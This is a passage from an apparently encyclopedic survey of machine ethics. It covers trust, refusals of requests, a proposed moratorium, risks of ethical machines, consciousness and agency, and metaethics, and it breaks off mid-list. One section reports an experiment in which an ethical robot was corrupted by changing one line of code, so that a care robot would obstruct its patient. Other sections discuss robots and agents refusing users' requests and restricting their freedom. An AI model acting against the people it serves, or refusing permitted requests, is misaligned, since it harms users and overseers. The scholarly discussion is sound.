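The Andersons and others have suggested that moral competence would increase public confidence in robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public would be trusting. If it is the algorithm, they say, it has to be open to scrutiny. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct, and if it is the development process, that needs standards and certificates. They also distinguish trust from reliance, since people feel betrayed when someone they trust lets them down but only disappointed when a machine does. They find it inconsistent to argue for moral machines both on the grounds that robots are unpredictable and on the grounds that people will trust them.

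Rosas rejects the charge of inconsistency. He argues that dangerous unpredictability comes from robots that understand the world but have no moral directives, so giving them moral directives would make them more trustworthy. Formosa and Ryan, however, distinguish trust that a thing will behave predictably from trust based on understanding why someone acts, and think that moral reasoning could increase the second while reducing the first. For example, a weapon that holds fire when it detects a child is harder to predict than a simple bomb, which explodes unless it is faulty, but the weapon's reasons are easier to approve of. They conclude that trust is not a general argument for or against building such machines.

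Winfield doubts that giving robots moral reasoning would make people trust them more, and notes that nobody will know without proper field trials. He thinks it is more important that robots can explain their actions. For example, an elderly woman should be able to ask her care robot why it did something, or what it would do if she fell, and learn over time whether it behaves as she expects.

In the 2025 study *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, sixteen participants, or 19 per cent, raised concerns about how robots would deal with morality. Many asked how a robot could find the right moral path when people disagree about it. Some also thought that anything able to make moral decisions must be accountable for the results. These comments suggest that describing a robot as moral may give some people a new worry, though they do not measure trust.

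### Refusing bad requests

In the film *Robot & Frank* (2012), a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him return to burglary. A robot with moral judgement might have refused, which is another reason for building one. A participant in the 2025 study also said that a robot needs some morality to stop people from using it to harm others, but then asked what is right and wrong.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that it is often unclear what counts as misuse, and that a robot restricts its user's freedom when it refuses requests. They imagine a woman who has been drinking at home and tries to drive away from a violent partner. A breath test in the car detects the alcohol, so the engine will not start. They also ask whether a robot should bring an elderly person a fourth glass of wine.

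Formosa and Ryan draw the opposite conclusion from the first example. The lock cannot take the woman's danger into account, so they see no reason to prefer it to a machine that could. Poulsen would never give a breath-test lock moral reasoning, because its job is to keep people safe. More simply, designers could add an emergency override, which would help the woman without any moral reasoning in the car, although some drunk drivers would use it too.

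The philosopher Erica Neely, also writing in the joint response, thinks whether the robot should bring the wine depends on what the robot is for. If it only extends its owner's reach, like a grabber for high shelves, it should bring the glass. If the owner has agreed to let it look after her health, it should probably refuse. But patients can withdraw from treatment, and a dying patient's comfort may matter more than her health. Neely thinks moral reasoning could help a care robot take all this into account. But she calls preventing misuse a bad reason for building artificial moral agents, since people can misuse almost any object.

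### Would they judge better than people?

James Gips suggested in 1994 that a robot could live as a moral saint, which few humans manage. Others expect robots to be impartial and consistent, and never to tire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin applies this idea to war, arguing that robots would not rape or pillage.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give three objections to building machines to be better moral judges than people. First, one cannot call a machine a better judge without a standard of moral truth, and consistency helps only if the machine is consistently right. Second, emotions may be necessary for moral judgement rather than an obstacle to it. Third, if practising moral judgement is part of a good human life, as Aristotle held, people could lose something by handing it over, even to a better judge.

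Formosa and Ryan reply that the comparison does not require moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. A driver with a fraction of a second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct. A car might have time to weigh moral considerations, and they think it is better to do so before a life-and-death decision. But explicit reasoning improves a decision only if the reasoning is sound. The comparison with a startled driver also leaves out engineers and lawmakers, who have years to think about crashes and could write the rule in advance.

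Rosas thinks that human wrongdoing usually comes from selfishness and favouritism rather than ignorance of moral norms, and that designers could leave these motives out of a machine. This is plausible, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. A robot soldier would have no desire to rape anyone, so it would need no moral reasoning to refrain. Arkin's robots would also follow the laws of war, but their lack of bad motives does not show whether they could judge who is a legitimate target.

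Winfield is the most sceptical of the joint authors. The few explicit ethical agents that existed when he wrote were laboratory prototypes, and he says none of them reasoned about morality better than a human. He concludes from his own experiments, in which a simple robot faced a balanced ethical dilemma, that it is a mistake to expect robots to resolve dilemmas better than people do. He thinks a machine as good as humans at moral reasoning would have to be a full ethical agent.

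### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on the sale of "robots claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", which would protect users and the rest of society while research continued.

It is unclear whether the proposal's objection is to the advertising or to the machine. If the word "moral" misleads buyers, regulators could forbid misleading claims and let manufacturers sell the same product under a plainer name. If the objection is to the reasoning itself, renaming the product would not address it, and regulators would need a test for moral reasoning in a machine.

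A ban would also prevent adults from buying a machine that they understood and wanted. Companies do not normally have to prove that the public needs a product before they sell it, so rejecting the existing reasons for building artificial moral agents is not enough to justify a ban. The critics would have to show that the machines are likely to do harm. Harm would be easier to show for robots that affect people who did not choose them, such as pedestrians or patients on a ward.

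In 2019 Winfield called the moratorium premature because commercial development had not started. If artificial moral agents ever became practical, he wanted public consultation first, and then stricter oversight than for other robots. His premise is now doubtful, because language-model agents on the market sometimes decline requests on ethical grounds without a person checking the decision. These agents may not fit van Wynsberghe and Robbins's 2018 definition, since most are software and not robots, and it is disputable whether a refusal results from moral reasoning or only from training. But if they do fit, a moratorium would require companies to withdraw products that people already use, so its supporters would need a much more exact definition.

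Herzog (2021) defends a similar division between research and use in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*. He thinks scientific work on these machines poses no direct significant threat, but warns against putting early versions to practical and economic use. In one of his thought experiments, a replica of a person's moral views makes what he calls "moral efficiency" possible. A manager with a replica might approve hundreds of decisions a day that he would otherwise have to think through. Herzog expects people who cannot afford a replica to be at a disadvantage if nobody regulates the market.

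### Making and acting

Sison and Redín agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins in rejecting artificial moral agents, but think there is a deeper reason to do so. They take it from Aristotle's distinction between *poiesis*, or making, and *praxis*, or action. Making aims at a product, and people judge it by its technique. Action in the moral sense expresses the agent's own character and purposes, and is good when it shows virtue, especially practical wisdom. Sison and Redín hold that machines can be instruments of making but can never act in this sense.

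Their argument depends on Aristotle's account of voluntary action. An act is voluntary if it comes from the agent's own will and the agent knows what he is doing. Judging it requires looking at what the agent does, what he intends by it, and the circumstances. Giving money to the poor is generous if the aim is to help them, but not if it is a publicity stunt. They argue that a machine has no will and that its goal comes from the people who wrote its algorithm. It can choose between means to that goal, but it cannot choose the goal or understand why it is worth pursuing. A care robot that hands over a tablet therefore performs no moral act, although the people who built it may have.

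This account conflicts with a goal many machine ethicists share. The Andersons do not want their machines to be able to act unethically, and Rosas hopes for a machine whose behaviour necessarily follows the moral law. Sison and Redín think an agent that cannot do wrong is probably not acting voluntarily, so a machine that met this goal would not be a moral agent.

A critic could reply that people do not choose all of their goals either, since many come from upbringing and biology. Sison and Redín would say that people can still reflect on those goals and make some of them their own. That leaves open whether a machine could do the same, and whether it would need to be conscious to do so.

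Even if Sison and Redín's argument succeeds, it is mainly about whether a robot that respects refusals deserves to be called a moral agent. It does not show that building one would be wrong. Fossa calls such machines morally sensitive tools and attributes their morality entirely to humans, which is close to Sison and Redín's view.

The objection has more practical force when applied to responsibility. Sison and Redín ask what anyone gains by delegating moral decisions to a machine that cannot answer for them, however fast it is. Formosa and Ryan suggest that the law could make owners or manufacturers liable, much as dog owners are responsible for animals they do not fully control. For self-driving cars, they also mention compulsory insurance or a tax on users. These arrangements would compensate victims, but they admit that some people would still want to see an individual punished.

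### Four risks

Cave and colleagues identify four risks of machine ethics. Ethical machines might fail or become corrupted, displace other value systems, become objects of moral concern, or weaken people's moral agency.

Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst corrupted an ethical robot, making it competitive or aggressive, by changing less than one line of code. Suppose a care robot scores each action by how much it would help a patient, giving 5 to fetching her glasses, 0 to waiting and −4 to blocking her way, and then takes the action with the highest score. If someone changes "highest" to "lowest", the robot will block her way, and its ability to predict what would help will make it good at obstructing her. Winfield thinks this makes ethical robots unusually vulnerable. The danger is clearest when the ethical rules take up only a few lines of code. A trained neural network may have no single line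 to change, but people can retrain it, and the damage may be harder to find.

The risk to other value systems comes from scale. Nurses in different hospitals may disagree about how hard to press a patient who refuses her medicine. If those hospitals all used robots from one manufacturer, its answer could become the rule in all of them. Herzog fears that early artificial moral agents would narrow the range of ethical arguments that people use. Poulsen would let each care robot adapt to its user's values within fixed safety limits. That would preserve more variety, but the manufacturer would still set the limits, and the robot would adapt to values that other people have good reason to reject.

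If a machine became an object of moral concern, its owner could no longer treat it simply as equipment. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that designers should avoid this by building robots that are not moral agents and that continue to serve humans. Formosa and Ryan think that simple machines such as their pedestrian-counting car would have no important moral status. They accept that conscious machines would have rights, but say this is a reason to treat them well rather than a reason not to create them, and they compare creating them to having children. The comparison is weak for commercial products, because a company that builds such machines to work for its customers would be creating beings with rights for a purpose that those rights might forbid.

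The last risk is that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the ability to make them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Formosa and Ryan reply that this could happen only if such machines became widespread, and that people would still practise moral judgement in their relationships, in choosing how to live, and through literature and video games. Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates' claim that writing would make people forgetful, and Neely points out that she does not leave all her arithmetic to a calculator. Sison and Redín doubt that all the kinds of practice Formosa and Ryan list are equally good for a person's moral development.

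None of these writers presents data on whether people's moral judgement declines when they use such machines. Any loss would probably be specific to the work people hand over. A nurse whose robot handles every refusal could remain a thoughtful friend and parent while losing practice at telling a considered refusal from a confused one. She would need that skill to notice the robot's mistakes.

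## Whether a machine can act rightly without being a moral agent

Most machine ethicists assume that an agent can do the right thing without being responsible for it. The Andersons defend this assumption against critics who say that machines cannot be ethical because they lack consciousness, free will and emotions. They accept that a machine would need intentions and some kind of free will to be held responsible, and that it would be difficult to establish that it had them. But they argue that a machine can do the morally correct thing without either, as long as it acts in the way people would consider correct in the situation and can justify the act by citing an acceptable ethical principle that it is following.

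In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) call this proposal radical because it makes moral competence depend on meeting a standard and giving suitable reasons, not on how the agent reaches its decision. But the words "that it is following" mean the process still matters, since a machine that recited one principle and acted on another would fail.

People already separate right action from responsibility when they judge young children. A three-year-old who hands back a dropped purse has done the right thing, although nobody would have blamed her much for keeping it.

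Part of the dispute is over what "moral agent" means. *When is any agent a moral agent* defines moral agency by whether others can appropriately hold the agent responsible. By that definition, the Andersons' machine is not a moral agent, and they do not need it to be one. Behdadi and Munthe count anything that can do right or wrong as a moral agent, so the same machine qualifies. Misselhorn thinks some artificial systems can be moral agents in a basic sense, but not full ethical agents like humans.

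Two cases can help separate verbal disagreements from real ones. Suppose a patient refuses her tablet on Monday, and a nurse checks that she understands the risk, accepts her decision and makes a note for the doctor. On Tuesday the patient refuses again, and a robot that has no experiences of any kind does exactly the same. The robot cites a principle for its behaviour, and that principle is what caused it to act as it did. Anyone who thinks the nurse acted rightly and the robot did not has to say what the robot's conduct lacked.

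### Do machines act at all?

Moor describes two arguments for drawing a "bright line" between full ethical agents, such as adult humans, and everything else. The first is that only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all, and the second is that no machine could become a full ethical agent. He rejects both. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, thinks Moor was wrong to reject the first. On Wandmacher's view, there could be moral machines, but they would have to be full moral agents, and a machine that only models moral behaviour is not an agent of any kind.

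The philosopher Deborah Johnson, whose account Behdadi and Munthe set out, gives premises that lead to a similar conclusion about computers:

1. All behaviour has causes, but only an action has an explanation in the agent's internal mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. Computers have no such states of their own. Whatever intentionality they have comes from the people who designed them.
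3. Computers therefore behave but do not act.

If only actions can be right or wrong, then the robot did nothing right when it accepted the refusal.

The nurse accepted the patient's choice because she wanted to respect it and believed that the patient understood the risk. The robot has a stored state that represents the patient as understanding the risk, and a goal that makes it wait in such cases. Whether these count as a belief and a desire depends on what beliefs and desires are. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that none of the most popular theories of belief requires any feeling. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, compares artificial agents to groups such as companies. Many philosophers think a group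 has intentions if it has states that play the right role in what it does, and he argues that many artificial agents already have such states.

Moor compares machine ethics to computer chess. A chess program has no consciousness, but it receives the information it needs, processes it well and plays chess. The comparison works because the rules of chess define a move without mentioning anybody's state of mind. Some moral acts are similar, such as giving a customer the correct change or leaving a patient alone when she asks. But an apology normally expresses regret, so a robot that regrets nothing can produce the right words without apologising. A bright line between machines and moral agents is therefore more plausible for acts like apologising than for leaving a patient alone when she asks.

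### Does right action require consciousness?

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma writes that it seems irrational to praise or censure something that is not conscious. He thinks praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can experience states like pride and shame. Under his 2009 definition, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Himma thinks a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and sufficiently like a human being, so he does not rule out artificial moral agents.

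Suppose the nurse and the robot each ignore the patient's refusal and force her to swallow the tablet. It makes sense to reproach the nurse, who can feel ashamed. Reproaching the robot would be pointless, and Moor would have engineers repair it instead. But this is a difference in responsibility, which the Andersons already accept. It gives no reason to deny that forcing the tablet on her was wrong in both cases, or that accepting her refusal would have been right.

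Semler argues that an agent does not need consciousness to recognise what is right. She examines four capacities that moral agency requires: acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding why those reasons matter. An agent that has never felt pain can still know that people want to avoid it, that causing it is bad, and how pain affects what they do. She describes understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. Her test case is a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but experiences nothing. The zombie harms someone, explains why this was wrong, and offers compensation. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible, which goes further than the Andersons do.

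The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that an agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler replies that people know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. This reply is incomplete because those people have all felt pain themselves. Semler admits that nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative.

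A philosophical zombie behaves like a human by definition, so it shows at most that right action without consciousness is conceivable. An actual robot without feelings might make mistakes that a nurse would not, such as missing the fear behind a patient's joke. If so, consciousness would help with acting rightly in practice, as good eyesight does, without being part of what makes an act right.

Gudmunsen has a different argument against the consciousness requirement. He argues that people are competent at judging who is a moral agent but do not know which other beings are conscious, so consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency. Because one can reply that people do know other humans are conscious, he limits the claim about ignorance to non-humans. But people can apply a concept competently without knowing everything it depends on. They could recognise gold long before they knew about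 atomic numbers, even though whether something is gold depends on its atomic number.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a robot could make decisions that matched or surpassed human moral decisions but could not make them for the right reasons. As Behdadi and Munthe quote them, they argue that acting for the right reasons requires phenomenal consciousness (having experiences that feel like something), practical wisdom, or the intuitions needed for reflective equilibrium. They hold that an artificial intelligence could never have any of these.

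This counts against the Andersons only if an act must be done for the right reasons to be right, which is not true even of conscious agents. A second nurse might accept the patient's refusal because she wants to go home early. Most people would say that she did the right thing for a bad reason. Her motive would affect their opinion of her and give them reason to worry about evenings when respecting a patient's wishes would keep her late. But it does not mean that she should have forced the patient to take the tablet.

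The robot is also more reliable than this nurse, because its behaviour depends on whether the patient understands the risk, not on when the shift ends. Semler would say the robot can act for a moral reason in the full sense if it believes that respecting the refusal is right and wants to do what is right. Behdadi and Munthe think people who deny that machines can have practical wisdom are assuming what they should prove, unless they have an independent argument for it.

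The Andersons cannot dismiss reasons altogether, however, because they appeal to Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it. Kant was interested in the worth of the agent's motive. If their machine has no motives, they can use only a weaker form of his distinction, in which the principle causes the behaviour. That is enough for honest explanations and predictable conduct, but not for the moral worth Kant had in mind.

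### Do good decisions need emotion?

The Andersons treat emotion as a more complicated case. They agree that acting morally requires sensitivity to suffering, and that humans get this sensitivity from empathy, which depends on having had similar feelings. But they think engineers might train a machine that has no feelings to take suffering into account. They add that emotions often stop people from doing what they know is right.

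The computer scientist Rosalind Picard defended the opposite view in 1997. She relied on the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who found that people who lack emotion keep making the same bad decisions or cannot decide in time. A nurse without emotion, for example, might still be comparing ways to help a patient who was already falling. Damasio's finding is a serious problem for the view that emotion only interferes with decisions.

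In reply, the Andersons suggest that evolution may have arrived at good decision making indirectly. Engineers can design a machine to learn from its errors, discard unpromising options early and decide with limited time and knowledge. Damasio's evidence shows that human decision making depends on emotion, but it does not show that all decision making does. It does show that something has to serve the functions emotion serves in people, so designers who leave emotion out need to supply a substitute and test it.

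Semler makes a similar point about empathy, distinguishing cognitive empathy (representing what another person feels) from affective empathy (feeling it too). Psychopaths tend to have only the cognitive kind, and some philosophers conclude that moral agency requires affective empathy. Semler answers that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their problem may be another defect, such as poor self-government. Moor would give robots a theory of human needs, including their outward signs. A robot could use such a theory to infer from a patient's short answers that she was frightened, but only if the theory covered people who hide their fear well.

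### Free will and design

Moor suspects that people connect ethics with free will because humans have to resist temptation. If engineers could build a robot without selfish desires, it would have no temptation to resist. Moor asks why such robots could not be more like angels than like people.

Johnson objects that a machine is always the product of human decisions, however independently it behaves. On this view, the nurse's conduct is her own, whereas the robot's belongs to its designers. The reply to Sison and Redín's similar argument applies here too, since biology and upbringing also shaped the nurse. Gudmunsen still sees a difference. He thinks machines that respond well to moral reasons are usually not responsible, because they rely on somebody else's moral judgement, and that most designed systems lack the necessary autonomy. He therefore looks to artificial evolution, in which a system's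 values could develop without anyone choosing them.

In *Autonomous Reboot*, White discusses a Kantian version of the conflict between freedom and guaranteed good behaviour. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens had pointed out that a Kantian machine would have to be rational and free, while machine ethicists want machines that are perfectly ethical.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues define an explicit ethical agent partly by uncertainty. They require that the best available theory of the machine's behaviour identifies certain actions as ethical, and that nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of them. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner near a toddler at the top of the stairs. If the makers can prove that it will never push a child, it is only an implicit ethical agent, and a push would be a defect like a toaster's electric shock. If they cannot prove this, but its behaviour generally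 fits a theory on which pushing toddlers is wrong, people can begin to ask whether the cleaner itself is to blame for a push. By this definition, a care robot would stop being an explicit ethical agent if its makers became certain that it would always respect refusals. Parents and patients would prefer the certainty, so explicit agency in this sense is a fallback for when no guarantee is possible.

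### Agency without a mind

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that moral agency does not require a mind at all. They gave three criteria:

- Interactivity: the agent interacts with its environment.
- Autonomy: the agent can change itself and its interactions without immediate influence from outside. Behdadi and Munthe rename this "independence", because philosophers usually mean something stronger by autonomy.
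- Adaptability: the agent can alter the way it makes such changes, depending on how its interactions turn out.

Whether something meets the criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", roughly the set of features an observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders think the traditional requirements come from looking at adult humans in too much detail.

A tablet dispenser that interacts with the patient and unlocks itself on a timer each morning is interactive and autonomous, but it is not adaptable because it never learns. A robot that learns when the patient is most willing to take her medicine could meet all three criteria, and so could a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections. If the filter deleted an email calling the user in for urgent treatment, Floridi and Sanders could call it a source of evil without blaming it, and engineers could modify or remove it.

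This is useful for deciding what to repair when no single person planned the harm. But the spam filter has no concept of a patient and cannot give a moral justification for what it does. The criteria therefore support less than the Andersons want, because they allow a machine to be a source of good or harm without showing that it can tell the two apart.

Separating wrongdoing from responsibility also creates what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap. Suppose a learning robot wrongs a patient in a way its makers could not have predicted. If the robot is not responsible because it is a machine, and the makers are not responsible because they could not have known, nobody is to blame. Some philosophers suggest that designers or users could agree in advance to accept responsibility. Behdadi and Munthe object that if blame depends on what an agent deserves, one agent cannot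 remove another's blame by volunteering to take it. Their objection applies only if the robot deserves blame. If it does not, the hospital may still be responsible for putting an unpredictable machine on the ward, unless using it was a reasonable decision.

### Replacing the question

Behdadi and Munthe conclude that philosophers should ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility, instead of asking what moral agency requires and whether machines have it. They argue that writers on the subject use one name for many different concepts of agency, and that settling the dispute would not tell anyone what to do with the machines.

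A hospital, for example, could ask whether a robot's judgement may count as a second opinion, or whether a nurse who followed its advice should share the blame for a mistake. The answers would depend on the value of the work, the dangers to others and the effects on human relationships. Behdadi and Munthe mention a comparison between machines and trained dogs, and suggest that very advanced machines might be more like children, whom people hold responsible for more things as they grow up.

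One advantage of this approach is that different practices can have different requirements. A robot might be accurate enough to sort patients by urgency even if punishing it would be pointless. But the approach doesn't avoid all of the old questions, because whether punishing a robot is pointless depends partly on whether it can feel anything or learn from the punishment. Behdadi and Munthe accept these considerations as reasons for or against a particular practice.

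They also recommend that people err on the side of caution and mistake some machines for moral agents rather than exclude real ones. That could be a serious mistake if it let a hospital's managers blame a robot for their own decisions. They leave open what they call the demarcation problem, which is that any test strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some humans. If a moral agent must be able to feel shame, for example, a person who cannot feel it would not count as one.

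### Could an AI have ethics of its own?

The functional conditions in Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, are much more demanding than Floridi and Sanders's. Lu wants to distinguish an AI system's own ethics from the ethics that its designers impose on it, and proposes three capacities as the threshold:

- Moral reasoning: the system can work out which moral principles it should follow, as well as apply principles that it has received.
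- Moral intentionality: it intends to do what is right and avoid what is wrong, on the basis of principles from its own reasoning.
- Moral reflection: it examines its own moral framework critically and can revise it when it finds inconsistencies.

None of these requires consciousness, and Lu leaves open whether a system with all three would be responsible for its actions. Lu argues for the threshold by analogy with board games. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, massive search and human-written rules for judging positions could explain its success. AlphaGo later found new Go strategies that professional players began to study. Lu thinks the best explanation is that AlphaGo had its own insight into the game. Similarly, if a machine developed moral principles that nobody had given it, and people learned from them, the best explanation might be that it had its own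 ethics.

Lu claims that current language models lack all three capacities. They produce moral judgements by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), they refuse harmful requests because of external constraints, and they change in response to feedback because training rewards some outputs over others. Lu presents these points as descriptions of how the models work and does not test any model.

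By Lu's own reasoning, the descriptions do not settle the matter. AlphaGo chose its moves by calculating the probability of winning, and its designers chose winning as its goal, but Lu does not think either fact deprived it of insight. If a simple description of the mechanism does not rule out insight in Go, then predicting tokens cannot by itself rule out moral reasoning. An important difference is that winning shows that a new Go strategy works, whereas no comparable result could show that a new moral principle was an improvement.

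To test for moral reasoning in Lu's sense, researchers could describe an invented practice that no existing rule covers, ask a model for a principle, and see whether it applies that principle to new cases in which most people would answer differently. Comparing a model's moral verdicts with people's would not be enough, because Lu does not count producing satisfactory verdicts as moral reasoning. Researchers would struggle to be sure that the training data contained nothing similar to the invented practice. But people also build their principles from inherited ideas, so requiring complete originality would exclude almost everyone.

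Evidence about intentionality would have to come from how a model behaves when nobody has mentioned ethics. A model that books a patient's appointments might find that it could get an earlier one by exaggerating her symptoms. If it had previously said that honesty matters and then declined to exaggerate, that would be some evidence that the principle guided its choice. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could alter the model's internal representation of honesty and its choice changed as a result. Lu could still reply that training had put the intention there, but would then need to explain why a nurse's honesty is her own if she learned it from her parents.

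Researchers could study reflection by showing a model pairs of its own verdicts and telling it that each pair conflicts, when half of them only appear to. A model that gives way every time is being agreeable rather than examining its views. Researchers would also need to check whether a justified revision lasts. A model without stored memory normally loses the revision when the conversation ends, so Lu's denial is most convincing for reflection in such models. Lu's argument leaves the question open for the other two capacities.

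### Which goals survive if the separation fails?

The objections considered here do not show that right action requires consciousness or free will. But if Wandmacher is correct that anything less than a full agent never acts, the field could still keep most of its goals in another form. Strictly speaking, a robot could not do wrong, but a patient could still be hurt, and a hospital could still use a robot to deceive her. Designers would aim for behaviour that harms nobody and violates nobody's rights, and they would test it as before.

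Programs that advise people would be affected least, because the nurse who takes the advice is a full agent. She should still be able to understand and check the reasons for the advice, since otherwise she would only be deferring to the program. Programming an ethical theory could also still expose gaps in it, as in the kidney example, whether or not any machine ever acts.

Explicit principles would still be useful in practice. The Andersons would have to give up the claim that a machine with such principles does the right thing, and instead describe it as a device that reliably produces the behaviour a good agent would choose. The goal of building moral agents would be much harder to achieve, because only a full agent would meet it.

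The right-reasons objection could matter even if a machine can act rightly without being responsible for its actions, because people may be entitled to more than a correct decision. In discussing robot judges, Semler says that anyone who wants a conscious judge to pass sentence must explain what consciousness adds to that decision. Perhaps a prisoner is owed a hearing from someone who can appreciate what years in prison would be like. If so, a robot judge would be unacceptable even if its sentences were always fair, but the same reasoning would not count against a robot that brings a patient her tablets.

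## Whether there are correct moral answers for a machine to follow

The Andersons' claim that a machine can do the right thing assumes that there is a right thing to do. Ethical relativists would say that nothing is right for everyone. Some hold that whatever a society approves of is right in that society, and others that whatever a person thinks right is right for that person. The Andersons object that relativism would leave nobody able to criticise heinous acts. They also point out that most people regard some acts, such as slavery or torturing a baby, as absolutely wrong, even if a whole society approves of them. They answer the common claim that relativism is more tolerant by arguing that a relativist cannot hold anything, including tolerance, to be absolutely good.

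The Andersons think relativism appeals to people because of two facts that do not support it. Societies have different customs, but many customs raise no ethical question, and a robot can respect them. Experts also disagree about hard issues such as abortion, but that does not make every view equally correct.

These arguments show that relativism has consequences most people would dislike, but not that it is false. A relativist can still condemn slavery by her own society's standards, although she must admit that a slave-owning society could defend it by its own. The point about tolerance affects only people who accept relativism because they think it is tolerant.

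### Consistency and completeness

Anderson and Anderson answer the questions they list about completeness and consistency. They say that a machine's ethics cannot be more complete than the ethical theory people have accepted so far, and that consistency, meaning never giving contradictory answers, matters more than completeness. They want a framework that engineers can update as experts settle disputed issues, and they hope machines will not have to act in too many disputed areas.

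Suppose a care robot has a principle for when patients refuse medicine, but it does not cover patients with dementia. Its designers can fill this gap by telling the robot to fetch a nurse in such cases. Now suppose the robot has two rules: never press a competent patient to take medicine she has refused, and always press a patient to take medicine she will die without. When a competent patient refuses a life-saving drug, the robot must both press her and not press her. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program using it could derive permission to do anything.

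Designers can also look for contradictions without knowing which moral theory is true. But consistency is a low standard, since a robot could meet it by pressing every patient every time. Incompleteness is also a practical problem for a robot, because it cannot hand every hard case back as an adviser can. Its designers have to choose what it does by default, even if it only waits, and in disputed cases that choice is a moral decision about the question they hoped to leave open.

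### What agreement among experts shows

The Andersons start from cases on which experts agree. For their program MedEthEx, they took the correct answers from a 1989 discussion of similar cases by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that bioethicists in general would accept them.

Even a proven consensus among bioethicists could have several explanations. They might agree because they have found the truth, because they studied the same books, or because hospitals rarely appoint people with very unusual views. The Andersons also suggest that agreement is easier in medicine than in business or law because the goal of medicine, the best possible health of the patient, is ethically defensible. From that sort of agreement, a designer can learn what follows from the goal, but not how much the goal should count against a patient's freedom.

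Agreement among the experts of one period cannot prove that a moral verdict is correct. Aristotle defended slavery, and many educated people did so for centuries after him. Agreement is better evidence when people with different traditions and interests reach the same verdict independently.

People disagree about plenty of questions that have correct answers, so moral disagreement doesn't prove that moral questions have none. But it may still make confidence in a moral answer unreasonable. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, calls this the sceptical problem and separates it from the practical problem of what a machine should do while people disagree. Expert agreement helps more with the practical problem. If nearly every bioethicist would accept a competent patient's refusal of a minor painkiller, a robot that accepts it is unlikely to do anything people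 would regret, whatever the reason bioethicists agree.

### Four views of moral judgement

Metaethical theories differ over what a designer is doing when she tries to give a robot the right answer about a refusal.

- A moral realist believes in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. The designer is trying to discover those facts, much as a doctor tries to find out what is wrong with a patient. Lu warns that a realist machine with a mistaken list of moral facts might rigidly impose harmful policies.
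- For a relativist, a robot might behave differently in two countries and be right in both. But relativism gives little help when a patient and her nurse bring different standards to the same ward.
- An error theorist, such as the philosopher J. L. Mackie, thinks moral statements claim to describe objective moral properties, and that they are false because no such properties exist. The designer could still treat morality as a useful fiction and make the robot minimise some measure of harm. Lu's worry is that such a robot would have no principled way to notice when the measure was a bad one.
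- An expressivist thinks that a moral statement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and does not describe a fact. The designer could train the robot to predict which acts people approve of. It might then reproduce their prejudices, and it would have no principle for settling conflicts between their attitudes.

Michał Klincewicz and Lily Frank, whose work Lu reports, find a similar pair of risks in programs that give moral advice. A realist would treat the program as a "moral microscope", but without a reliable way of knowing moral facts, the program may treat a bias as a moral fact. If human attitudes make things right or wrong, it is unclear why anyone should consult a program about right and wrong. Klincewicz and Frank add that common biases, such as being swayed by how a question is worded, are a problem on either view.

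In practice, a realist and an expressivist might build the same robot, because both would have to train it on human judgements and look for mistakes by comparing those judgements with one another.

### Does the field need moral realism?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that the question of whether moral facts exist has limited significance for AI design. Designers can only align a machine with somebody's beliefs about value, not with value itself. If there are moral facts and people's beliefs track them, that is one good reason to use those beliefs. Another is that shared values help communities cooperate and keep their relationships stable.

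Oesterheld, in his essay for Reducing Suffering, rejects moral realism but still wants machine ethics to succeed. He compares ethics to mathematics, where a crisis over the foundations led mathematicians to state their axioms explicitly. He suggests that people could look for moral axioms that everybody can accept, and let these define moral truth. The comparison makes ethical disagreement look easier to handle than it is, because mathematicians who disagreed about the axiom of choice, a disputed assumption about infinite collections, could develop set theory both with and without it, while a hospital has to either accept a patient's refusal or override it.

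Agreement alone is also not enough. If everyone who ran a hospital agreed that its robots should ignore refusals from poor patients, the robots would be acting as agreed, but the patients would still have a serious complaint. Supporting that complaint requires a moral standard that can count against a local consensus, but it does not require realism, since an expressivist can disapprove of the hospital's policy as firmly as anyone. The field therefore needs moral commitments but can leave open what, if anything, makes them true. Realism matters more to people who hope that machines will discover new moral truths, because that hope depends on there being such truths to discover.

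### Building in moral uncertainty

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that designers should respond to disagreement among moral philosophers by making machines "fundamentally uncertain about morality". He relied on work by the philosopher William MacAskill. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) follows Bogosian's account, in which the central method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. It works like this:

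1. List the possible actions and the moral theories under consideration.
2. Give each theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely it is to be correct.
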